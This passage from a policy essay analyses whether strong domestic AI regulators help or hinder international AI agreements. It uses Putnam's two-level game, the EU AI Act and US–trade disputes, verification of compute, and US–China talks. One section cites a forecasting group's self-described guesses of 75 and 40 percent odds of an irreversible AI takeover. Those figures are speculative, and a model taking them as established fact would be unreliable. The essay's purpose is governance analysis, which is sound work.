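Even a real floor would block fewer agreements than the example suggests, because many agreements only set minimums. If the two governments agreed to allow nothing weaker than 45, American developers would keep following their own law at 50, and the United States would still be complying with the agreement. The floor is an obstacle when an agreement imposes a single common rule. It is also an obstacle when each country must admit models the other has approved, because the United States would then have to accept models built under a limit of 45.

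As the Schelling conjecture predicts, a floor can also improve the terms for the negotiators it binds, if they want strict limits. With a floor of 50, splitting the difference produces a limit of 55 instead of 50. That hurts the American negotiators in the example, but would help them if the two countries swapped positions. A floor of 65 would still prevent a deal after the swap, because China would then accept nothing above 60.

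### The cost of reopening a settlement

Legislatures can change their laws but may be unwilling to do so for a foreign government. An AI law is usually a compromise between ministries, parties and companies, and a request to amend one clause gives all of them a reason to reopen other clauses. Putnam quoted a 1969 essay in which Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state, saw a growing reluctance to "hazard a hard-won domestic consensus in an international forum".

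Putnam argued that leaders have a fixed investment in certain policies and in the coalition that supports them, so they will hesitate over a deal that threatens either, even if it could win approval. His example is the 1978 talks on the neutron bomb. A Christian Democratic government in West Germany might have been able to ask the United States to deploy the weapon there, but this was nearly impossible for a Social Democratic government. A president who had built a majority around a strict AI law would have a similar problem if Beijing asked for a looser one.

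The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is a useful test because it was already law when a powerful trading partner began pressing for looser digital rules. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and Fortune (2025) called it one of the strictest AI regulations in the world.

In mid-2025 President Trump was threatening a 50 percent tariff on all EU exports. His officials also objected to two EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and American negotiators wanted the talks to treat digital rules as trade barriers. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said that these laws and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. Brussels Signal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that this disagreement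 was one reason the two sides' joint statement was late.

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework*, published in August 2025, lists what the EU offered instead. The EU said it intended to abolish tariffs on American industrial goods and buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also ruled out network usage fees and promised more flexibility in applying its carbon border charge. The statement includes a general commitment to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but does not mention the AI Act.

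The argument then moved to steel and aluminium, which the deal had left out. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered lower tariffs on both metals if the EU rolled back its technology rules. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, gave a reason close to Kissinger's when he defended the rules as "democratically adopted by us through a very thorough legislative process" in Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025).

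By April 2026 Šefčovič had agreed to a "digital dialogue" with Washington, but he still ruled out concessions on legislation. Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reported that the EU was prepared to involve the American government in implementing its rules. Corlin and Tadeo (2026), in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, reported that the 50 percent tariffs on steel and aluminium remained.

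This made the deal smaller but did not prevent it. The European Parliament approved the wider trade agreement by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, noted that the vote did not settle whether the platform laws would survive American pressure. The EU kept its rules out of the bargain, as a negotiator with tied hands would hope to, but it did not get the steel deal.

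### How firmly the law tied the EU's hands

The EU refused to trade away its digital rules, but in the joint statement it undertook to propose changes to its directive on corporate due diligence, which makes large companies answerable for environmental and social harm in their supply chains. The changes would cover the directive's rules on civil liability and climate plans. The directive and the AI Act are both dated 13 June 2024 and both came through the EU's legislature, so legal lock-in alone cannot explain why the EU treated them differently. The difference must lie in how much the EU's leaders valued each law, or in what they thought they could get through Parliament.

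A year after the promise on due diligence, American officials were still urging the EU to ease its supply-chain laws, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). The Commission can promise to propose an amendment but cannot pass one alone, which can lead to involuntary defection.

The EU reopened its AI Act two years after adopting it, while telling the Americans that such laws were not negotiable. In November 2025 the Commission was considering delaying parts of the Act as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to a streamlined version in June 2026.

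Some of the EU's firmness may have been for show. Thomas reported in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words* that officials expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns about the platform laws, whatever Ribera said in public. Negotiators gain by exaggerating their constraints, so their statements are weak evidence of how constrained they are. The United States also put pressure mainly on the platform laws, so nobody learned how the EU would have responded to a serious offer in exchange for changes to the AI Act.

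The Act had a clearer effect on who could negotiate. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the EU approved the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, reasoning that the EU alone should join because it already had common rules on the subject. According to its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the European Commission had negotiated with "consistency with the AI Act" as one of its goals. The Act thus narrowed what the EU would accept, but it also removed the need for 27 separate national ratifications.

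The European Parliament, which must consent to agreements of this kind, has set out conditions for future ones. Its resolution *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) asks that digital trade agreements preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also calls for independent researchers to have access to the source code of AI systems. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but a government that wanted to guarantee its developers' secrecy would find those terms hard to accept.

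This kind of lock-in depends mainly on how strict the domestic law is, because a lenient law leaves little to defend. The regulator's independence makes lock-in worse if politicians cannot tell it to apply the rules more gently. An agency that only tests models, with no contested law behind it, has no political settlement to protect.

### Ways around a domestic settlement

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by including an equivalence clause in the law, which accepts foreign rules or tests in place of domestic ones if they give similar protection. The 2025 joint statement has two examples from outside AI. The United States and the EU said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, and they reaffirmed a 1998 agreement under which American organisations can check telecommunications equipment against EU requirements. The telecommunications arrangement may be easier to copy for AI because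 it shares only the testing and leaves the EU's rules as they are.

In the numerical example, an equivalence clause might let the United States accept a limit of 45 with inspections, if the regulator judged this as safe as a limit of 50 without them. But the clause moves the veto from the statute to the regulator, which will need the capacity to assess foreign models and tests. The regulator will also need to trust whoever ran the tests, and American officials might accept a result from a British laboratory but reject the same result from a Chinese one.

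Domestic rules also need to change as the agreement does. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a deal between the NATO countries and China that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. The signatories would raise the cap in steps once they met agreed conditions, such as progress in safety research. If American law set its own fixed cap, American developers would have to stay under it while their Chinese competitors trained models with more computing power. American developers would expect this and might oppose the agreement from the start. Congress could avoid the problem by tying the domestic cap to the international one, but it would give up some control over its own law.

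Equivalence is harder when two countries regulate for different purposes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observed that China's AI rules are strict and binding, like the EU's, but mainly aim to control information. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, restrict chatbots from producing content related to the "subversion of state power". The 0-to-100 scale does not capture this difference. Two countries could both score 80 and still be unable to accept each other's rules as equivalent, and making both sets of rules stricter would not bring them closer. The Carnegie Endowment expected disagreements over domestic rules to spill over into global governance.

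Governments could respond by agreeing on less. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggests a treaty limited to preventing global catastrophes from AI. It would leave out human rights and constitutional values, on which governments disagree, and member states could handle enforcement themselves. In its resolution, the European Parliament similarly asks for a "global minimum floor of protections" against the most serious risks, with like-minded countries free to go further. Neither idea would require China or the EU to change its rules on what chatbots may produce. But Bayer would give governments a veto over the treaty's basic ethical standards, and the same disagreements could return there.

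### When protection at home replaces a treaty

A regulator may also weaken support for an agreement by doing its job well. In Putnam's terms, good domestic rules shrink the win-set because people lose less if talks fail.

A hypothetical voter puts the harm from unregulated AI at 10 points. Six come from products used in her own country, such as biased hiring software, and four from AI developed and used abroad. An international agreement would remove all 10 points but bring higher prices and unwelcome foreign inspections, drawbacks she puts at 7 points, so she supports it. Then a domestic law removes the 6 points of local harm. The agreement can now remove only the remaining 4 points and still has 7 points of drawbacks, so she opposes it, though she is as worried about AI as before.

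Voters satisfied with domestic regulation may also stop paying attention to AI policy. If the people who worried about hiring software lose interest, companies and security agencies will have more influence over whether an international agreement passes. Both may object to foreign inspections more strongly than the voters did.

The argument depends on rules that are stringent, or that people at least believe are stringent, but not on a capable regulator. A strict law that nobody enforces could reassure the public just as well as an enforced one, until something went wrong.

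The argument is weakest where it assumes that most of the harm is local. If 8 of the voter's 10 points came from abroad, the agreement would still be worth 8 to her after the domestic law had passed, and she would still give up 7 to get it. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that countries cannot easily keep many AI models within their borders. A regulator that can stop a company from selling biased hiring software still cannot stop a foreign developer from building a system that escapes human control. Good domestic rules should therefore reduce demand for treaties on consumer protection much more than for treaties on catastrophic risks.

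Domestic law may also reduce the burden an agreement would add. Suppose 4 of the 7 points came from making products safer, which the domestic law already requires. The agreement would then take only another 3 points from the voter and save her 4, so she would support it again. Whether domestic law replaces a treaty or makes one easier to reach depends on whether it reduces the treaty's remaining benefit or its remaining burden more.

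This argument is deduced from Putnam's model, and little evidence from AI politics supports it. The EU is a partial counterexample. It has one of the world's strictest AI laws, yet its Parliament called for a global floor in May 2026, partly because of the cross-border effects of advanced AI. But the public's views may differ from Parliament's, and nobody can know whether Europeans would have pressed harder for a treaty without the AI Act.

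### Restraint given away in advance

A government that restrains its own developers before reaching an agreement may give away what the other side wanted from one. Suppose China wants strict limits mainly because they would slow American companies, whose models Finke estimates are about seven months ahead of China's. If Congress imposes a limit of 50 on American developers without waiting for a deal, China gets much of what it wanted and gives nothing in return. An agreement at 50 would add restrictions only on Chinese developers, so Beijing has little reason to sign one. If Beijing holds out for at least 55, the feasible range shrinks from 40–60 to 55–60. If it holds out for 65, there is no deal.

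The restraint may also shrink the American lead. If the domestic limit delayed American developers by four months, they would be only three months ahead, and a later offer to slow down further would be worth less to China. Finke expects the size of the lead to strongly affect governments' incentives to join an agreement.

This argument requires strict rules and, unlike the other arguments, a regulator with some capacity to enforce them. An unenforced limit would not slow American developers, so China would gain nothing from it.

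Congress could protect its bargaining position by making the limit conditional. The law might expire after two years unless China adopted a comparable one, so that Beijing would have something to lose by refusing. For the threat to work, American politicians must be able to lift the limit, which they could not do if an independent regulator controlled it. They must also seem willing to lift it, but if the limit protects Americans from dangerous AI, Chinese officials may reasonably expect Congress to renew it whatever China does.

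The United States can offer more than restraint, however. In the 2025 joint statement, the EU planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, and Washington said it would try to facilitate exports of AI chips once those requirements were in place. Even with a domestic limit on training, Washington could still offer China chips or warnings about dangerous incidents, if security officials at home allowed it.

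The argument also assumes that China would see only disadvantages in limiting its own developers. Finke instead imagines signatories that fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If the Chinese government feared losing control of its own systems, it would have reason to limit them even if the United States had already restricted its own. Unilateral restraint harms negotiations most when the other government wants to catch up and has little fear of what it is building.

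## The case that strong domestic regulators make agreements easier

A government that wins approval for an AI agreement still has to make its developers comply, and other governments will judge its promise by whether it can. Supporters of strong domestic regulation argue that it makes such promises believable. Regulation may also give negotiators the help of officials who understand the technology, and it may give companies that face rules at home a reason to want the same rules for their foreign rivals.

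### What a promise is worth

Suppose China is considering an agreement with the United States to limit the training of frontier models. China gains 10 points if American developers comply. If they don't, it loses 6, because its own developers will have held back without getting anything in return. If *p* is the chance that the Americans comply, the agreement is worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) to China, which simplifies to 16*p* − 6. China should therefore sign only if it thinks the chance of compliance is at least 37.5 percent.

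At 30 percent, the agreement is worth −1.2 points to China, and China refuses. If the United States then hires enough engineers and inspectors to raise the chance to 60 percent, the same agreement is worth 3.6 points and China signs, because better American enforcement has enlarged China's win-set.

A strong regulator helps only against involuntary defection. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Washington will want to keep its promise and, if it does, a 37.5 percent chance that it will be able to. Multiplying the two gives the original 30 percent chance that it complies. If a stronger regulator doubles the second figure to 75 percent, the chance of compliance rises to 60 percent. But if there were only a 35 percent chance that Washington would want to comply, the total would stay below the threshold even with a perfect regulator.

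The same arithmetic can roughly account for the risk of an extra veto. Suppose the stronger regulator can also refuse the agreement, and will do so 30 percent of the time. Without the regulator, China expects 30 percent compliance and doesn't sign. With it, the chance of an agreement is 70 percent. But if China had expected 50 percent compliance without the regulator, the agreement would have been worth 2 points and China would have signed anyway. Adding the regulator would then make the agreement more reliable but less likely to take effect. So a strong regulator helps most when foreign governments seriously doubt that a country can keep its commitments.

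Such doubts about the United States have some basis. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main model-testing body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. It also pointed to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, it was still unsettled which incidents were "critical" and had to be reported. US officials would have to settle a similar question about AI incidents before they could tell Beijing much through the new incident channel.

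### The gap between expertise and authority

An agreement also needs people who can work out its terms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) argues that both the United States and China have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know most about testing AI models often have little power, while the powerful agencies lack the specialised staff to evaluate frontier models. The table summarises its account of the main bodies.

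| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models | Any power over releases |
| National Security Agency | AI expertise, cyber operations and great influence within government | An obvious place in early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Cyber coordination and a major role in drafting the June 2026 executive order on AI | A mandate to evaluate models |
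| Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | A central place in a review process built around cyber risks |
| Treasury | The president's authority to lead the trade talks that produced the AI dialogue | A large staff or a traditional role in AI |
| State Department | Experience of arms control and strategic stability | An arms control framework that clearly suits commercial products |
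| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registration and security assessments for generative AI services | A specialisation in frontier risks |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and growing influence over AI policy | Technical expertise in model safety |
| Foreign Ministry | Representation in international AI talks | The rank, budget and technical staff to direct other ministries |
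| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A growing ability to evaluate models | Authority over national security priorities |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network of the country's leading AI safety institutions | Testing work of its own and formal authority to negotiate |

An agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about models that pass some threshold of danger would be hard to carry out. CAISI could help write a test for the threshold, but its arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers are voluntary. China's Foreign Ministry could accept the test but could not order other ministries to apply it. The two sides would also struggle to pair up their experts, because CAISI is a government agency and CnAISDA is a network whose members do the testing.

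CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. The order's test for advanced cyber abilities is also secret. This secrecy matters for the delivery argument because China has to rely on its own estimate of American compliance, and what American regulators can do will not affect China's decision if China cannot see it.

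Asia Society concludes that when leaders endorse talks without capable agencies behind them, the result is "a channel, not a process". Its main evidence is the first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House generalists ran the American side, and the channel did not survive the change of administration.

That is one case, and the missing experts may not have been the reason it failed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the new administration also revoked a 2023 executive order requiring developers to report very large training runs. Those rules ended even though they had a working administration behind them. Asia Society treats mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and uses weak agencies to explain why talks may achieve little even when leaders want them to succeed.

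Some agreements need hardly any domestic regulatory capacity. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to test a commercial model or monitor a data centre to honour that, because the promise concerned weapons that the two governments already controlled.

Shallow agreements of this kind also require less trust. If China would gain 3 points from American compliance and lose only 1 from a breach, it should sign at any chance of compliance above 25 percent. For a deep agreement, suppose the gain is still 10 but a secret American breach would cost China 30, because the United States might gain a decisive lead. China would then need a chance above 75 percent, and the regulator that raised it to 60 percent would not be enough. A researcher who counted signed agreements could therefore find that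 regulatory capacity makes no difference, even if the important agreements depended on it.

### Who would check what

To enforce an agreement that limits the computing power a developer may use to train a model, somebody has to know who owns large numbers of AI chips, find out what the chips are used for, test the finished models and punish developers who exceed the limit. National regulators are the natural choice for these jobs because they can demand a cloud provider's billing records, interview whistleblowers and fine developers who lie.

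*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that auditors working inside AI companies, backed by government penalties, should be enough to enforce domestic rules. The auditors would have the same access as senior employees and could check how each company divides its computing power between serving customers and developing new models. Software that produces cryptographic proof of what a computer has run could add some assurance. Companies could defeat it by physically tampering with their data centres, but the group thinks they are unlikely to try.

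A foreign government has more to worry about than a domestic regulator does. Washington might help an American company hide a training run, and it has resources for tampering that no company can match. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks an international agreement needs stronger checks built into hardware, such as devices that monitor traffic on a data centre's network. The agreement would also have to deal with "dark compute", or undeclared chips. Choosing auditors would take longer too, since Washington and Beijing would both have to accept them.

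The technology for domestic checks is further along than the technology for checking a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already collect billing records that show who is using how many chips. Software can recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Counters already built into some chips could help a regulator whose companies cooperate, but a hostile operator could interfere with them. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip would suit a treaty better. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and another 4 years to deploy it widely enough.

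The most plausible division of work is for national regulators to collect the information and for an international body to check that it is complete. The body could compare declarations with electricity use, look for heat from undeclared data centres, and certify the measuring equipment. According to the study, it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, even if it remains possible, as in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

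Under this division, capable national regulators are necessary for a deep agreement but cannot make one trustworthy by themselves. They are also not yet doing their part of the work. The same study found that AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they used, with no independent technical check. An international inspector would therefore have only unverified figures to compare.

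Governments might develop domestic and international tools together. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP recommended that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity jointly. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that the science is at an early stage, and that it is still unclear what is technically possible or which tools would be most useful at home and which abroad.

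### Why regulated companies might want a treaty

Domestic rules may also create a demand for international ones. If the United States requires expensive safety tests, American developers bear a cost that developers elsewhere avoid. They can move some of their work to a more lenient country, or threaten to, which is known as *regulatory arbitrage*. The American government could relax the tests to keep developers from leaving, or it could apply them to every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer is based. But if other governments did the same with different tests, every developer would face conflicting requirements.

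*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies have to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules. Governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests, while companies respond strategically and sometimes try to capture the regulators. A common standard would reduce both risks, so countries with similar interests may try to harmonise their rules in clubs. A domestic regulator also has a reason to support such a club, because it loses influence over any developer that leaves its jurisdiction.

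However, Lancieri and colleagues also expect strong resistance to harmonisation, because governments have different interests and the stakes are high. That resistance pushes countries back towards isolation. They illustrate the argument with examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. Their argument gives more reason to expect common rules among the United States and its allies than between the United States and China.

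A company can also escape an unequal burden by getting the domestic rule repealed. Suppose a testing law costs an American developer 8 points, 3 for the tests and 5 in business lost to unregulated foreign rivals. A treaty that imposed the same tests on the rivals would recover the 5, but repeal would recover all 8. If a campaign for a treaty has a 40 percent chance of success, it is worth 2 points to the company. A campaign for repeal is worth as much with only a 25 percent chance, so the company should lobby for the treaty only if it thinks repeal is less likely than that.

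Legal lock-in makes some deals harder, but it also gives companies more reason to seek equal treatment abroad, because they have fewer ways to escape a law that politicians are afraid to reopen or a regulator that politicians cannot easily overrule. The EU weakened that incentive when it streamlined its AI Act, since companies could conclude that lobbying at home works. In the United States, public opinion might help a strict law survive. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll which found that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast.

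Leading developers' proposals only partly fit the theory. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and help policymakers judge whether it needs more domestic safeguards or international coordination. Such institutions would build capacity, but the blueprint leaves open whether to seek a treaty. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI.

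Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for both coordination with China and continued controls on exports to it. Export controls restrain Chinese developers without an agreement. They also give Beijing a grievance, which may make an agreement harder to reach. Companies can therefore want their foreign rivals restrained, as the theory predicts, and achieve this through a policy that does not help diplomacy. But this is only a partial test of the theory, because American developers do not yet face the strict domestic law that should make them want a treaty.

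### Regulating at home before negotiating

In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Several proposals since then would have the United States restrain its own developers first and seek an agreement with China later.

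AI Futures Project had published a scenario in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. Its August proposals put domestic regulation first. One version would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

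The group offers three reasons why the United States should not wait for China. China might follow, because it also wants AI development to be safe, and the two countries could end up with similar rules before they signed anything. If China did not follow, experience running the domestic system could help set up an international one later. If the countries never reached an agreement, the United States would still have time to slow down before China caught up.

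The last reason concerns the objection that a country gives away its bargaining power by restraining itself in advance. The earlier example, in which a four-month delay cut a seven-month American lead to three, assumed that Chinese developers would keep advancing at full speed. AI Futures Project argues that much of their progress comes from copying American algorithms and from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped. If China took a year to close a seven-month gap at a steady rate, a four-month halt would shorten the American lead by about 2.3 months, to about 4.7 months.

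The group would also keep the restraint conditional. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China accelerated. Like any conditional limit, this requires a regulator with a great deal of capacity but little independence.

Domestic rules would not remove the need for an agreement either. In an illustrative calculation, AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development goes ahead at full speed, and at about 40 percent under strict domestic regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China. The group says these figures are guesses, but they show why someone who shares its view of the risks would still want a treaty even after domestic regulation had worked as planned. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about one year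 from domestic measures.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a similar path in three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where there were legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei described the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

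The middle step resembles the clubs that Lancieri and colleagues expect. Amodei is more guarded about China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, and criticises him for inflaming relations with China, the government whose cooperation matters most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He again supported coordination with China alongside export controls.

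Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for AI Futures Project that Amodei gives international coordination too small a role. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate. The signal could work because a government would be less likely to hold back its own companies if it did not believe in the danger, whereas it might ask a rival to slow down only to get further ahead.

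The essay *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow AI progress alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model. If it could, domestic regulation would make an agreement with China less necessary. But AI Futures Project estimates that it could do so for only about a year. The United States would therefore still need to negotiate, though it would have time to begin.

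So far, China has not responded as advocates of domestic-first plans hope. Leicht and Singer reported that its Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". They attribute the dismissal partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. This is weak evidence about Lifland's idea, because China was reacting to an appeal from company leaders, not to an actual American pause. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. If so, China would have been persuaded by its own experience, and American regulation might have had little to do with the change.

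The domestic part of the plan is also uncertain. Leicht and Singer expect that companies will have to agree on a standard and a way to check it before the government makes the standard compulsory and takes it abroad. In September, they saw little interest from President Trump and thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

### When capable agencies serve rivalry

Agencies that can test and control AI can use those abilities to keep agreements with other countries, but also to act against them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described two examples from June 2026. Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national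 security concerns it did not define.

The Commerce Department's order shows that the US government can restrict a frontier model quickly. A foreign government could see that as proof that Washington can enforce an agreement, or as a warning that it will use control over AI against foreigners. Similarly, Asia Society notes that CAISI's expertise makes it indispensable to talks with China, but that its role in sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies' models makes it an awkward partner.

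Suppose a stronger American regulator raises the chance of American compliance from 30 to 60 percent, as before, but also makes a breach more damaging, because American officials could use what they learned from Chinese disclosures to plan cyberattacks. At 60 percent compliance, the agreement is worth signing for China only if the loss from a breach is no more than 15 points. If the loss is larger, China does better not to sign, even though the regulator has made the United States more likely to comply.

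Access to models causes suspicion in both Washington and Beijing. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system properly without access to it, which US officials can easily take as an attempt to obtain American technology. A capable US regulator needs close cooperation between the government and AI companies, but that cooperation strengthens Beijing's belief that the companies are part of the American security state.

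These suspicions should matter less where both governments mainly fear third parties. Asia Society thinks technical exchanges may be easiest to begin on the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since neither country wants this ability to spread. It would then be hard to leave the Energy Department out of the exchanges, because it already tests models for some of these dangers. Cyber risks are harder to discuss because each side suspects that the other's experts also work on attacks.

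## The case that domestic approval matters little for AI agreements

People at home may have little real say over AI agreements, although arguments about whether strong regulators help or hinder such agreements assume that they do. An American president can make most kinds of agreement without a vote in Congress, and China's leaders answer to no electorate. Rivalry between the two countries may also so restrict what they can sign that legislators and regulators affect only the details.

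### How presidents avoid a vote

The United States has several ways to make a commitment to another country. The table draws on Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*.

| Route | Approval needed at home | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | An ordinary law passed by both houses, before or after the talks | North American Free Trade Agreement |
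| Sole executive agreement | None, but the subject must fall within the president's own constitutional powers | The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War |
| Non-binding commitment | None | The 1975 Helsinki Accords on security and human rights |

A treaty is the hardest of these to complete. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. If a condition changes what the United States has to do, the other country must accept it too, which reopens the Level I negotiation.

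Congress can approve whole categories of agreement in advance. In 2018, it authorised the executive to make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign countries. A similar law could let a president exchange reports of AI incidents with other governments without a congressional vote on each exchange.

U.S. presidents now send the Senate very few treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023) reports that Bill Clinton's administration submitted about 23 a year, George W. Bush's about 12 and Barack Obama's about five. Donald Trump's submitted five in total in its first three and a half years. Executive agreements, which are binding but skip the Senate's treaty vote, make up more than 90 percent of U.S. international agreements, according to estimates Mulligan cites. They have also become less common, falling from an average of 257 a year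 under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

Non-binding commitments have taken their place. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 of them, partly through freedom of information requests to over 20 federal agencies, and the true number is certainly higher. A government lawyer told them that the Defense Department alone concludes "many hundreds and hundreds" each year. The executive branch maintains that it can make such commitments on almost any topic. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Other countries have also turned to non-binding commitments. A legal scholar in Mexico reports that 70 percent of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry there for review are non-binding.

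All this weakens the Schelling conjecture as well as the Senate's power. In the 1970s, American negotiators could tell Panama that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. If they give China the same warning about an AI agreement, Chinese negotiators can answer that the president should make it an executive agreement instead.

A 1961 arms control law still generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. The law would probably cover a binding ban on certain AI weapons. It might not cover a cap on the size of commercial training runs, although a senator could argue that frontier models have become military assets.

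Congress has also tried to find out what presidents are agreeing to. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) traces the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 to concern that presidents were bypassing the treaty process, sometimes without Congress's knowledge. The act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of executive agreements. A 2022 amendment extended this duty to non-binding instruments that could have a significant impact on foreign policy, but exempted those made under defence or intelligence authorities. An understanding between two militaries about AI could therefore go unreported to Congress. Reporting does not give Congress a veto, but it can bring in opponents who would not otherwise have known about the deal.

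### What presidents lose by avoiding a vote

A president acting alone can usually drop a commitment that a predecessor made alone. Melnick and Smith use the Iran deal as their example. Obama concluded it in 2015, Trump campaigned against it, and the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iranians then elected a more hawkish president, Ebrahim Raisi, who demanded more sanctions relief in return for reviving the deal.

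Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties tend to last longer than congressional-executive agreements. A working version of the paper covered 7,966 American agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. In it, Nyarko estimated that a typical treaty had a 15 percent chance of ending during that period, compared with 50 percent for a typical executive agreement. The gap remained after he controlled for subject, partner country, president and the party balance in the Senate.

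Nyarko's explanation is that a president who takes on a difficult Senate vote shows unusual commitment to the deal. If so, the vote is partly a sign that an agreement was going to last anyway, and sending a weak AI agreement to the Senate would not make it durable. But Beijing would still have a reason to care which route Washington chooses. If a president insists on a non-binding text, Chinese officials may reasonably wonder how hard she would work to keep it.

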